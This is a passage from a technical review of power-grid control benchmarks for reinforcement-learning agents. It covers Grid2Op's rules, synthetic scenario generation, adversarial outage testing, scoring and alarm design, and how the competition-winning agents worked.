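Each environment can load its own values, so a particular benchmark may not have used the defaults. In MARL2Grid-TR, Marchesini and colleagues write that lines disconnect after exceeding their limits for "more than three consecutive steps". This corresponds to a setting of 3 and gives the agent five minutes more than the default does. According to the documentation, some settings have no effect unless the environment's rule checker uses them. A paper that reports a survival rate without these values omits information about how hard the task was. For instance, with both cooldowns at zero, an agent could flip the same switch every five minutes all month, which no operator would allow.

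After solving the power flow, Grid2Op disconnects every line above the instant threshold and every line that has used up its allowed steps of overload. It then solves the power flow again, rechecks the lines, and repeats until nothing more trips or the solver fails. A whole cascade can therefore happen within a single step, before the agent can act again.

A quirk in the code speeds up long cascades. During the rounds, the simulator adds one to a line's overload count after every new power-flow solution, although no simulated time has passed. A line that has only just become overloaded can therefore trip in the same step if two rounds of other trips come before it.

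Between steps the counter errs the other way. It measures how long an overload lasts but not how large it is, and it returns to zero as soon as the loading drops below 1. With the default settings, a line that repeatedly runs at 1.9 times its limit for two steps and then at 0.99 times its limit for one never trips. Since heat grows with the square of the current, the line produces on average 2.7 times the heat it would at its limit. A real conductor would sag or suffer damage. An agent rewarded only for survival has no reason to avoid this pattern, and the pattern would not show in its survival rate.

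### When the episode ends

An episode runs until the scenario's data ends unless a failure, called a "game over" in the code, stops it first. This happens if the generators cannot deliver the required outputs, the power flow diverges, or a load or generator loses its connection to the grid. Under the last rule, cutting off one small town counts the same as blacking out the whole network.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, a copy of the release notes, designers have been able to let an episode continue after an agent disconnects a load or generator since version 1.11.0. This option is also off by default. Without it, an agent cannot cut off one district to save the rest, which operators do as a last resort. The simulator is stricter than reality in this respect, so a failed episode may represent a local outage that a control room would have contained.

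An overloaded line does not by itself end an episode. A run can have many overloads and still finish with a perfect survival rate, provided that each one clears before it causes a disconnection that ends the episode.

### A worked example with three lines

In a simple example, three substations, A, B and C, have an identical line between each pair, and each line has a limit of 55 MW. A generator at A sends 90 MW to a town at C, and B has neither generation nor demand. The direct route from A to C uses one line, and the route through B uses two.

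In the DC approximation, the flow on each line is the angle difference across it divided by its reactance x. As much power must leave B as enters it, so B's angle lies halfway between those of A and C. The angle difference across the direct line is then twice that across each of the other lines, so the direct line carries twice the power. Of the 90 MW, 60 flow on the direct line and 30 through B. This overloads the direct line, although the two routes could carry 110 MW between them, because the split depends on the lines' reactances and not on their spare capacity.

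With the default settings and an agent that does nothing, the simulator produces the following sequence (loadings in brackets):

| Step | Direct line | Both lines through B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 MW (1.09) | 30 MW (0.55) | First overloaded step on the direct line |
| 2 | 60 MW (1.09) | 30 MW (0.55) | Second overloaded step |
| 3 | 60 MW (1.09), then trips | 90 MW (1.64) after the trip | The whole flow moves to the route through B |
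| 4 | Out of service | 90 MW (1.64) | Second overloaded step on the route through B |
| 5 | Out of service | 90 MW (1.64), then both trip | C goes dark and the episode ends |

The blackout comes 20 minutes after the first overload. If the limits were 40 MW, it would come ten minutes earlier, because the trip in step 3 would load the lines through B to 2.25 times their limit. That is above the threshold for instant disconnection, so they would disconnect in the same step.

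Redispatch prevents the cascade. If a power station at C produces 10 MW and the generator at A produces 10 MW less, only 80 MW has to travel. The direct line carries two thirds of that, 53.3 MW, and its loading falls to 0.97. Slightly more than 7.5 MW of redispatch would be enough.

The agent first sees the overload in the snapshot from step 1, so it can act only in steps 2 and 3 before the line trips. To prevent the trip, the station at C therefore needs a ramp limit above 3.75 MW per step. At 5 MW per step, the direct line is still overloaded in step 2, at 1.03 times its limit, but falls to 0.97 in step 3. At 3 MW per step, it still carries 56 MW in step 3 and trips.

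Switching does not help in this network. If the agent opens either line on the route through B, all 90 MW go over the direct line, and if it opens the direct line, they all go through B. If the lines through B could carry 100 MW each, the agent could open the direct line at no fuel cost and keep every loading at or below 0.9. But the town would then depend on a single route, and a fault on that route would cut off its supply.

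The redispatched network has a similar weakness. All its loadings are below 1, so the simulator detects no overload. But if lightning took out the direct line, 80 MW would flow through B, a loading of 1.45. To satisfy N-1 in advance, the operator would need 35 MW of generation at C instead of 10. Alternatively, the station at C could hold another 25 MW in reserve and deliver it within minutes of the fault. An agent that learns only from overloads finds the cheaper 10 MW solution, and its weakness would appear only in a run where the direct line failed.

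### Counting the topology actions

With redispatch, an agent chooses one number per generator. Busbar splits are much harder to count, and published counts differ even for a single substation. RL2Grid's formula gave 55 reconfigurations for the substation with four lines, two generators and one load, but Marchesini and colleagues report 63 for the same substation in MARL2Grid-TR.

Counting the splits by hand explains most of the difference. Each of the seven elements can go on busbar 1 or busbar 2, which makes 2⁷ = 128 assignments. Swapping the names of the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so only 64 are distinct. One of these puts every element on the same busbar and is not a split, which leaves 63, the number in MARL2Grid-TR.

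Seven of the 63 splits are useless because they leave one busbar without a line. In these, all four lines stay on one busbar and at least one of the two generators and the load moves to the other, which can happen in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways. Whatever moves is cut off, which causes a game over under the default rules. The other splits have lines on both busbars. The four lines can form two groups in seven ways (one line against three in four ways, two against two in three ways), and the generators and the load can then join either group in 2³ = 8 ways. This gives 7 × 8 = 56 usable splits.

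The formula in RL2Grid gives 55, but the correct count with a line on each busbar is 56. The formula subtracts the 2³ = 8 arrangements in which all the lines share a busbar, then subtracts 1 more for the unsplit arrangement, which is already one of those eight.

The benchmark does not seem to follow its printed formula. Its complete list for the 14-substation grid has 209 actions, which matches 188 splits across all substations, 20 line switches and "do nothing". Those 188 splits include all 63 at this substation. If the list is made up this way, seven of the listed actions at this substation would black out the grid when an agent uses them from the normal, unsplit state.

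Zetto and colleagues count 203 actions on the same network, excluding mirror images. This fits another convention, with 188 splits, 14 actions that return a substation to a single busbar, and "do nothing". Once a substation has been split, returning it to a single busbar changes the network, and an operator will want to do this when the trouble is over.

These discrepancies are small, but the number of arrangements doubles with each additional element, so a substation with 17 elements has 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 splits. One such substation would explain why the agent with the most actions in MARL2Grid-TR has 65,706. The 11 agents on the 118-substation grid have about 73,000 topology actions between them, so roughly nine in ten would concern a single substation.

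The usual model, with two busbars per substation, also limits the number of possible arrangements. Grid2Op has allowed more than two since version 1.9.9. With three, the seven elements have 365 distinct arrangements instead of 64, and the 17 elements have about 21.5 million.

All these figures are for changing one substation at a time. The 14-substation grid has about 1.4 billion complete topologies and the 118-substation grid has roughly 4 × 10⁷⁶, according to an introductory notebook for Grid2Op. Because the agent can change only one substation per step, it doesn't have to choose among all of these at once. It can still reach distant topologies through a series of single changes, but every intermediate topology has to keep the grid running for five minutes.

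### What a shortened list leaves out

Few learning methods work well with 73,000 actions, most of which are useless at any given moment, so benchmark designers and competition entrants shorten the list before training. Marchesini and colleagues tested sampled actions "in normal conditions" to produce RL2Grid's survival ranking. The harder level on the 14-substation grid includes the complete list, but on larger grids most actions are never available to the agent.

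A ranking of this kind favours actions that do no harm on an ordinary day. An action that rescues the grid after one particular line fails may do badly on every other day and drop off the list. Because the ranking tests each action separately, it can also drop two splits that help only in combination. At a very large substation, a random sample may miss the best arrangement.

Zetto and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They trained an AlphaZero-style agent on the 14-substation grid with three lists of actions: 203 actions without mirror images, 142 after a filter named for the N-0 standard, and 82 after a stricter one named for N-1. The agent learned fastest and most steadily with the longest list. They suggest that a short list can leave out the only way to relieve extreme congestion. Their agent uses simulation to search ahead, which helps it discard bad actions, so an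 agent that doesn't search might gain more from a short list.

Pruning also affects what a good score shows about safety. If the designers have already removed the actions that black out the grid, an agent can survive without having learned to avoid them, so its score is partly due to the pruning. When a TSO builds a new line or takes a transformer out for a season, actions that used to be harmless may become dangerous, and an agent trained on the old list of actions has no experience of telling the two apart. A report on such an agent should therefore state its survival rate, how its designers chose the actions and how many they discarded.

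### Trying an action first: the simulate function

Before acting, an agent in Grid2Op can test a candidate action by calling the function "simulate". The function returns a predicted snapshot of the next step, including the loading of every line and whether the episode would end, without advancing the real episode. The agent can test several actions and then take the best, and by default Grid2Op does not limit the number of tests.

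The function runs the same checks, power flow and automatic trips as a real step, but it uses forecast demand and generation instead of the actual values. It cannot account for future attacks by the opponent. Designers can also give the forecast its own settings, such as the faster DC approximation.

On the 14-substation network, an agent can simulate all 209 actions in each difficult step and choose the one with the lowest peak loading, without any learning. On the 118-substation grid, if one simulation took 10 milliseconds, simulating all 73,000 actions would take about 12 minutes, and the agent has only five minutes. Many agents therefore use a neural network to propose a few candidates and simulation to check them. Designers also build safety filters on the simulation function.

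The triangle shows that a warning from simulating only one step ahead can come too late. Suppose an agent does nothing as long as the simulation predicts that the grid will survive the next step. After steps 1, 2 and 3, the simulation correctly predicts survival. After step 4, it predicts failure for the first time. By then the direct line is out and the agent is not allowed to reconnect it, so the only remedy left is to add more than 35 MW of generation at C within a single step. At the start, slightly more than 7.5 MW, spread over two steps, would have been enough. An agent therefore also has to look at the predicted loadings or simulate several steps in a row.

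An agent can also use the function to look for N-1 weaknesses, though the basic rules don't require it to. The default rules allow one substation change and one line switch in the same step, so an agent can simulate a busbar split together with the loss of a line, and repeat this for every line on the grid. On the 118-substation network, which has 186 lines, checking 20 candidate splits takes 3,720 simulations, or about 37 seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

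The predictions are better than any control room could expect, because Grid2Op normally uses the same model to make them and to simulate the real grid. Every line has exactly the reactance and limit that the model assumes, and the agent knows the position of every switch. A TSO has a model that contains errors, and its measurements of the grid are noisy and incomplete. A related function in Grid2Op, which copies an observed state into a power-flow solver, comes with a warning that it fails if the observation is noisy or partial. The warning includes advice to consider a state estimator, a program that reconstructs the most likely state of a grid from imperfect data. TSOs depend on such programs every day. An agent that avoids overloads by simulating each action first has shown that it can choose well with a nearly perfect model, but its survival rate doesn't show how much worse it would do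 with an imperfect one.

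## Where the test scenarios and disturbances come from

The forecasts an agent receives in Grid2Op are accurate partly because the same program produces both the forecasts and the conditions that follow. In the L2RPN competitions and the benchmarks built on Grid2Op, that program is usually ChroniX2Grid, which RTE wrote to produce synthetic demand and generation data. Other parts of the simulator add the outages. The program and these other parts together determine which situations an agent can face in training and testing.

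### How ChroniX2Grid makes demand and weather

According to ChroniX2Grid's *Description of implemented models*, the demand of a town at time t is

load = P_max × weekly pattern × (seasonal pattern + σf)

P_max is the town's maximum demand, and the weekly pattern comes from a file. The seasonal pattern is a cosine that falls from 1 in early December to 4/7 in June, so demand at the same hour of the week is 1.75 times as high in early December as in June. The last term, f, is random noise that represents temperature, and σ sets its size.

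The program generates the noise by drawing an independent random number for each point on a coarse mesh over the map, at regular time intervals, and interpolating between these numbers in space and time. Neighbouring towns therefore have similar weather, and the weather changes smoothly over time.

Solar and wind output also combine a fixed pattern with noise. In the documentation's example, wind has three layers of noise, redrawn every five hours, every day and every two weeks. An exponential function then skews the result towards many low values and a few high ones.

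Hydro, nuclear and thermal power stations meet the remaining demand, plus an allowance for losses on the lines. An optimisation program divides this total among them at the lowest cost, within the limits of each station and the seasonal limits on reservoirs. The program ignores the capacity limits of the lines, so its schedules produce overloads that the agent has to deal with.

The program makes the forecasts by adding noise of a chosen size to the true values. Real forecasts also have more systematic errors. For example, if a storm front arrives three hours later than predicted, the forecasts for every wind farm in a region can be wrong at the same time.

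The designers of a benchmark also choose the mix of power stations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains that the designers of the 2022 competition deliberately favoured renewable generators and penalised fossil ones. An agent's score in that competition therefore measures its performance in a future that the designers selected.

### What the synthetic data lack

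ChroniX2Grid includes a module that compares its output with reference data, such as a transmission system operator's records. A good match on general indicators is much stronger evidence that the ordinary weeks it generates are realistic than that the rare ones are, and its formulas give specific reasons to doubt the rare ones.

In the documentation's example, the temperature noise has a σ of 0.06 and a new draw every 400 minutes. A cold spell that raised December demand by 12% for a week would need about 25 draws in a row at around two standard deviations or more, which practically never happens, although real cold spells do last a week. The documentation also describes separate noise for temperature, wind and sun, with nothing linking them, so a cold week without wind can occur only by coincidence. Designers can make the noise larger or more persistent by changing the settings, but cold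 and calm weather would still be unlinked.

ChroniX2Grid can instead generate wind and solar data with a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to imitate historical records. The supplied version works only in two-hour steps, produces two days at a time and does not model seasonal variation.

An operator's archive contains the forecasts made at the time, the faults that actually happened, and how operators responded, none of which these methods supply. The RTE7K dataset records real topology changes but not the power at each node. ChroniX2Grid supplies those power values, but it has no history of how a grid was run. Marchesini and colleagues list real data, or more realistic synthetic data, among the improvements that environments like RL2Grid still need.

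### Maintenance, hazards and the opponent

The agent can see the schedule for planned maintenance in advance. The line goes out of service at the scheduled time, and nobody can reconnect it until the work is finished. Grid2Op's documentation calls an outage without warning a "hazard". The opponent's attacks differ from hazards because they follow a decision rule, which can take the state of the grid into account.

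*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent that RTE built for the robustness track of the 2020 competition. It could cut 10 of the 59 lines on the 36-substation grid. To keep the task from becoming too hard, the designers chose lines that also underwent maintenance, since agents already had to cope with losing them. The opponent attacked once every 24 hours, at a random moment, and kept the line out for four hours.

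The opponent also chose the line at random, with a probability proportional to the line's current loading divided by its usual loading. This made it more likely to attack lines that were carrying more than they normally do. The weighting was a compromise between doing damage and spreading the attacks over all ten lines. Designers can also limit the opponent with a budget that grows a little at every step and shrinks with each attack.

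One later opponent in Grid2Op draws the time of each attack from a geometric distribution. This distribution is memoryless, so the agent cannot predict the next attack from the time since the last one.

Training against an opponent seems to help. Omnes and colleagues tested four leading agents with and without an opponent's attacks, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every scenario scores 80. One agent came from an earlier competition that had no opponent, and its score fell from 58 to 19 under attack. The three agents that had trained with the opponent fell from 71 to 61, from 64 to 52 and from 74 to 45. They also scored higher than the first agent without attacks. Because only one agent had trained without the opponent, the gap could have other causes.

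### Random outages and N-1 security

Grid2Op's documentation page *Opponent Modeling* describes the opponent as "closely related" to the N-1 criterion, but the opponent tests far fewer line losses. A transmission system operator that followed the EU rule on the 36-substation grid, with all 59 lines on its contingency list, would simulate the loss of each line every 15 minutes, or 39,648 losses a week. The 2020 opponent caused seven a week, each on one of the same ten lines.

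The triangle of 55 MW lines shows what a test without line outages can miss. With 80 MW going from A to C, no line is overloaded, but losing any one line would push the remaining route to 1.45 times its limit. Unless C has reserves that can respond quickly, the triangle can carry at most 55 MW from A to C under N-1.

Suppose this triangle is a corner of the 36-substation grid and its three lines are on the opponent's list of ten. The town at C uses 80 MW for two hours every evening and less than 55 MW the rest of the day, and the agent does not prepare for faults in advance. If the opponent is equally likely to pick any of the ten lines, the chance that it cuts one of the three during the peak is 3/10 × 2/24, or 2.5% a day. Outages that start earlier don't count because they give the agent time to prepare. The agent therefore has an 84% chance of avoiding such an attack for a week, or 100%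 if the three lines are not on the list. An N-1 check would find the weakness on the first evening in either case.

An agent can therefore have a high survival rate while leaving the grid in a state that no operator would accept, and Omnes and colleagues found signs of this among the leading agents. They switched the opponent off and simulated the loss of each of the ten lines in turn at every step of 24 test weeks. Their score counted the losses that caused no overload and gave 95% of the weight to the worst fifth.

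The competition's winner, an agent from Baidu, did clearly better than the rest. Whichever of the ten lines was lost, its grid was less likely to overload than one run by a simple program that only reconnects lines. But the runner-up, Huawei's agent, was hardly better than that program. Omnes and colleagues think that such agents rely on correcting problems after a fault. The researchers' score doesn't measure this ability because it records the overload before the agent can respond.

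EU rules allow an operator to count on remedial actions, but the operator has to know that a remedy exists. An agent's past rescues are weak evidence that it will find the next remedy. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a December day on which the Baidu agent survived the loss of a very high-voltage line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences too complex for operators to study easily. The agent then failed after another attack that "a human could most probably have solved".

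On a small grid, researchers can test every combination of a few line outages instead of choosing outages at random. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested an agent on the 14-substation grid with all 21,699 combinations of one to five lost lines out of 20. They also raised the load by 25%. Without an agent, the average survival figure fell from 70.2 after one loss to 0.9 after five. With the agent, it rose from 95.1 to 99.1. This rise is odd because each lost line leaves fewer routes for the power. The test may partly measure how fast the agent can reconnect lines, and reconnecting them is often impossible after a real fault.

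Papers on two of the main benchmarks, both by Marchesini and colleagues, acknowledge the gap. RL2Grid says that environments should handle N-1 contingencies exhaustively, or with adversaries tailored to the method under test, instead of using random opponents. MARL2Grid-TR lists "explicit N−1 security" as a missing piece of realism and calls for tests on rare but critical contingencies.

### Adversaries trained to cause blackouts

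An adversary that has learned which outages hurt a particular agent gives a harder test than a random opponent. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train such adversaries against winners of the two 2020 competitions. Each adversary could disconnect one line every 50 steps (about four hours), chosen from roughly a sixth of the lines.

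Without attacks, the Baidu agent completed all 864 steps of its three-day scenarios. It lasted 7 steps on average against the trained adversary and only 104 against random outages, although it had won a competition that included attacks. Attacks in the new test came almost six times as often as in the competition, so the agent's robustness did not extend far beyond the attack pattern it had trained on.

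The other winner, from the Korean university KAIST, won the competition that had no opponent. Its average survival on the 36-substation grid fell from 738 steps to 55 with random outages and 35 with the trained adversary. In a separate comparison, KAIST's agent survived 790 steps under normal conditions, while the third-placed agent from the same competition survived 451. Under attack by an adversary trained against KAIST's agent, KAIST's agent survived 18 steps and the third-placed agent 98. That training gave the adversary an advantage against KAIST's agent, but KAIST's agent also did worse than the third-placed agent against an adversary trained on a different, much weaker agent. An agent that performs better under normal conditions can therefore be less robust to attack.

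Pan and colleagues then trained the KAIST agent further under attack. The table shows the average number of steps it survived, out of 864.

| Attacks during the further training | Test without attacks | Random outages | Outages weighted by loading | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random outages | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Outages weighted by loading | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
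| Trained adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Retraining against the trained adversary helped the agent in every test, including the one without attacks, but the agent still survived less than half of the three days whenever there were attacks. Training with random outages, the kind that most benchmarks provide, helped slightly against random outages but not against the trained adversary.

These results come from ten test scenarios, and an adversary that causes an outage at the worst place every four hours is far harsher than the weather. But N-1 security requires the grid to withstand any single loss, including the worst one. If one well-chosen outage leads to a blackout, as it did in most of these runs, the grid was not N-1 secure under that agent's control.

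### Wrong measurements

In the tests described so far, the agent has always known the true state of the grid. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested an existing agent for the 14-substation grid by altering the readings it received, but not the grid itself. Their study is part of the AI4REALNET project and responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires AI in high-risk uses to be robust but doesn't specify how to measure robustness.

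Three programs altered the readings. The first imitated ordinary faults by dropping or distorting single measurements for half an hour on average. The second made small changes at every step to push the agent away from the action it would otherwise have taken. The third was trained by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere.

Tjhay and colleagues use "robustness" to mean how well performance holds up under such changes. They measure it by the total reward, the steps survived, the reward per action, the number of decisions that change, and how similar the new decisions are to the old ones. They use "resilience" to mean recovery, which they measure by how far and for how long the reward falls below its normal course, how long it takes to recover, and how closely the grid's state returns to what it would otherwise have been.

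Averaged over 35 episodes of up to four weeks, the losses differed sharply:

| Source of wrong readings | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Survival and total reward, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one per step | 6 | Above 90% (survival about 95%) |
| Random faults, a new one every step | 34 | Partly below 90% |
| Small changes at every step | 2 | Above 90% |
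| Trained adversary | 53 | Below 30% |

The agent coped well with random faults, although it took more actions to earn the same reward. The trained adversary changed only about one decision in 19 but cut the agent's survival time by more than 70%, so the timing of the errors mattered more than their number.

The measures of resilience are harder to interpret because an episode that ends in a blackout has no further drops or recoveries to count. They can therefore make the most harmful attack look mild. The reward took between 33 and 44 hours to recover on average, whichever program had altered the readings, and the trained adversary caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps. Tjhay and colleagues don't set passing thresholds, leaving that to future work with the people who would rely on the agent.

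Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar mismatch between how many decisions an attack changed and how much harm it did. They used CityLearn, where their agent ran the battery of a single building. One type of attack changed nearly every decision but had relatively little effect on electricity use. Another more than tripled electricity use, but its false readings were easy to spot. Attacks did only about a quarter as much damage to agents that chose from a fixed list of actions as to agents that could choose any value, and training with an adversary reduced the damage further. Results from one battery can't show whether the same holds on a transmission grid, but if it does, redispatch agents would be more exposed to false readings than topology agents.

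### Conditions that nobody generated

Testing an agent on generated scenarios measures its average performance on the distribution they come from. Hidden test scenarios can show that an agent has merely fitted the earlier ones. In a 2020 competition, one team's agent scored about 10 points lower on the hidden scenarios than on the validation ones. But the organisers drew both sets from the same distribution, so the hidden set could not show how agents behave outside it.

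In the adaptability track of that competition, entrants trained on data with 10% to 30% renewable energy, and some test scenarios went slightly beyond that range, to 32%. Marot and colleagues report that the seven scenarios no agent completed all had either 27% or 32%, while at least one agent completed each scenario with 17% or 22%. Unfamiliar conditions may not fully explain these failures, because 27% was within the training range and three of the seven scenarios began with so many overloads that they were probably impossible. More renewable energy made the task harder as well as less familiar, and the test can't separate the two effects.

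A simple formula shows how much depends on the conditions left out. Let q be the share of real weeks that resemble the generated ones, s the agent's survival rate in those weeks, and u its survival rate in the others. Its survival rate on the real grid is then

qs + (1 − q)u

Even if s is 100% and only one week a year falls outside the generated range, the agent's behaviour in that week is unknown. It may well be the week of an ice storm or a long cold spell, when the operator most needs help. Entrants in 2020 could train on hundreds of simulated years. Hundreds more from the same program would make the estimate of s more precise but would not help estimate q or u. To estimate q, a TSO would have to compare the generated weeks with its own records. To learn something about u, it could reconstruct past incidents from those records and test the agent on them.

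## Scores, and how agents have done on them

Most papers on grid agents report the survival rate. If an agent completes tᵢ steps of scenario i, and there are N scenarios of T steps each, the survival rate is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ/T

An agent that finishes every scenario has a survival rate, S, of 1. Because S averages survival times, it does not give the number of blackouts. An agent with a survival rate of 0.95 over 100 simulated months may have blacked out the grid halfway through ten of them, or about a day and a half before the end of all 100. The difference would matter very much to a transmission system operator, but papers often report only the average.

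### The competition score

The L2RPN competitions rank agents by cost. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, list its components as power losses on the lines, redispatch and outages. Marot and colleagues describe how the organisers of the 2020 competition turned an agent's cost in each scenario into a score with four fixed points:

- −100 for a blackout at the very start
- 0 for the same cost as the do-nothing baseline
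- 80 for completing the scenario
- 100 for completing it and also cutting operating costs by a further 20%

An agent's final score was its average over 24 hidden weeks, two from each month of the year.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a blackout costs far more than anything else, demand is constant, and the score is linear between its fixed points. If the do-nothing baseline lasts 1,000 of a week's 2,016 steps, an agent that lasts 1,508 steps scores 40, because it survived half of the remaining steps. If the baseline lasts only 50 steps, an agent that fails at step 40 scores −20, although it failed only 50 minutes earlier. Marot and colleagues found this part of the scale too harsh, since agents could lose up to 20 points over a few steps.

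No team earned any of the last 20 points, which were for reducing energy losses, so the practical maximum was 80. Baidu's agent won both tracks, with 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. On the robustness track, nine of the 24 weeks were too hard for every agent. Almost all of them were in winter, when demand is highest.

Later competitions had more aims. Pavão, Guyon and Marot (2022) set one task in which entrants had to balance production and consumption, reduce energy losses and keep people and equipment safe. Artelys, the company that came second in 2023, says in its *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) that a key aim that year was to limit the carbon emissions caused by an agent's remedial actions. A single score that combines such aims is harder to interpret because an agent can offset weakness in one with strength in another.

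### The reward used in training

The reward that an agent maximises in training need not match the score that ranks it. Competition entrants could design their own, and Baidu's team used the simplest one available, the time survived. RL2Grid fixes the reward for everyone as

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

The survival term is a positive constant, scaled by episode length. The overload term is based on the lines' spare capacity, includes a fixed penalty for each disconnected line, and lies between −1 and 1. The cost term lies between −1 and 0. Marchesini and colleagues tried several weights and chose α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, with η = 0.3 for topology tasks and 0.6 for redispatch.

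RL2Grid also uses a discount factor γ of 0.9, the lowest of the three values tried. At that value, a reward four hours away counts less than 1% as much as the same reward now, so RL2Grid's published agents have almost no incentive to look further ahead.

For redispatch, Marchesini and colleagues use a simpler reward in MARL2Grid-TR, one minus the average loading of all connected lines. On a large network, a single overload barely changes this average. If all 186 lines of the 118-substation grid have a loading of 0.3, the reward is 0.70, and if one line rises to 1.3, the reward falls only to 0.695. The agent still has a reason to prevent a blackout, since a blackout ends the rewards, but it has to learn from experience that a single overloaded line can lead to a blackout.

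Zetto and colleagues trained the same tree-search agent on the 14-substation network with different rewards. The agent's peak survival rate was highest, at 98.4%, with a binary reward that gave 1 for each step in which the grid was running and 0 for a game over or an illegal action. A reward based on the highest line loading and the number of disconnected lines gave 92.8%, one based on energy losses gave 83%, and a weighted mixture of four aims gave 56%. They suggest that penalties for minor changes in loading can make the search abandon a sequence of actions that would have saved the grid.

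But the binary reward gave the best agent in this experiment no incentive to avoid overloads that clear in time, so a TSO would need to see its overload record as well as its survival rate.

### Scoring an agent's warnings

The organisers of the 2021 competition also scored agents' warnings, because an agent that fails without warning gives a human supervisor no chance to step in. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. An agent that expected to lose control could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which represented a human operator's limited attention. The budget grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3, and an agent with less than one unit could not raise an alarm. The simulation had no operator, so an alarm did not change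 what happened next.

An alarm counted only if the grid failed between 10 and 60 minutes later. The organisers took 35 minutes as ideal, because an operator needs time to study the problem. At 1.5 alarms a day, these windows cover about 5% of the time, so raising alarms at random would rarely work. The alarm score for each scenario was:

- 100 if the agent completed the scenario, with or without alarms
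- 100 × (1 − |35 − m|/25) if the agent failed m minutes after a valid alarm, multiplied by 0.67 if it had named the wrong area
- −200 if the agent failed without a valid alarm

The scores in the paper's results fit a slightly different formula that squares the fraction |35 − m|/25. With it, an alarm 45 minutes ahead would lose 16% for its timing instead of 40%.

The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost score 70%. An agent that was going to fail anyway scored 90 points more with a perfect alarm than with none.

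The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave valid alarms before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by their scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area, while guessing among three areas would get about three right. In six of the other seven failures, the best alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. Marot and colleagues write that such failures often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. They conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

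A simple alarm rule raises an alarm if one line is out of service and another is overloaded. Combined with an agent that never acts, the rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios. Combined with an expert program that simulates many actions and takes the best, it gave valid alarms in 10. A second version also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, which raised the figures to 21 and 13 respectively.

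A passive agent's failures are easy to foresee because nothing stops an overload from developing into a blackout. An active agent clears most overloads itself, so a rule that raises alarms in response to overloads wastes the budget on false alarms, and the agent's remaining failures have more complicated causes. A TSO that installs a more capable agent may therefore have fewer failures but get less warning of each one.

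In 2023, the competition replaced alarms with alerts. RTE (2023) combined the 2020 cost score with scores for alerts and renewable energy use. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the alerts as warnings of dangerous contingencies, so they are closer than alarms to the N-1 analysis that operators already carry out.

### How the winning agents worked

Two teams won in 2019. One trained a neural network on easy situations before hard ones and let it act without simulating its actions first. According to van der Sar and colleagues, every later winner used simulation. The other team simulated its deep Q-network's top choices at each difficult step and took the best one. Later entrants built on this method of using a trained model to shortlist actions and then checking them in simulation.

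KAIST's agent, which won in spring 2020, learned to value the topology an action produces instead of the action itself, so its network needed far fewer outputs. A fixed rule reconnected any line that had dropped out. Later in 2020, Baidu's team cut a list of more than 70,000 actions to 1,000 and trained a network to propose candidates from it for simulation. Standard training methods could not handle the simulation step, so the team used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that score better. The strategy added 10 points to the team's score in the last days of the competition.

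Huawei's team, which placed second on the robustness track, first built a program that searched for good actions without learning. It scored 40 to 45. The team then trained a neural network to imitate the program. The network scored about 40, and close to 50 after further training with PPO.

The 2021 winner reused Baidu's network and action list, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and used redispatch when topology changes were not enough. The 2022 winner used a tree search over about 2,000 actions and a separate optimisation program for redispatch. The 2023 winner, a PPO agent from the French company La Javaness, used a similar program for redispatch. La Javaness had shortened the action list by searching separately for actions that help during overloads, actions that help after attacks on lines, and actions that prepare for such attacks.

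Programs that choose their actions without learning have often finished close behind the winners. On the adaptability track in 2020, an expert system that simulated 200 chosen actions in order came second with 49.32 points, less than two points behind Baidu. The runner-up in 2021 simulated every action on a list of 208 and took the one that reduced the highest loading most. It used a neural network only to help decide when to raise alarms. In 2022, the second-placed and third-placed agents used no learning. Alibaba's team, which came second, had tried reinforcement learning but could not get a better result with it.

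### One algorithm on one small network

Several groups have run PPO on the 14-substation network. Their results should be similar, since they use nearly the same network and an algorithm with the same name. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) reports a further result on one-week episodes, while the benchmarks already described use four-week episodes.

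| Study | Topology actions | Hand-written rules | Scenarios behind the score | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues, MARL2Grid-TR | All splits and line switches | None | Two years of test data | 0.38 |
| Zetto and colleagues, basic PPO | Not specified for this agent | None named | Not specified for this agent | 0.40 |
| Marchesini and colleagues, RL2Grid | 50 chosen by survival ranking | None | Training scenarios | 0.74 |
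| Dogoulis and Cordy | 209 | Not specified for this agent | Five unseen weeks | 0.83 |
| Zetto and colleagues, Rainbow PPO | Not specified for this agent | Several | 101 scenarios | 0.92 |
| Marchesini and colleagues, RL2Grid | The same 50 | Return to the original topology | Training scenarios | 0.97 |
| Marchesini and colleagues, RL2Grid | The same 50 | Idle while all loadings are below 95% | Training scenarios | 0.99 |

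(Rainbow PPO is a version with several refinements, including a different reward.)

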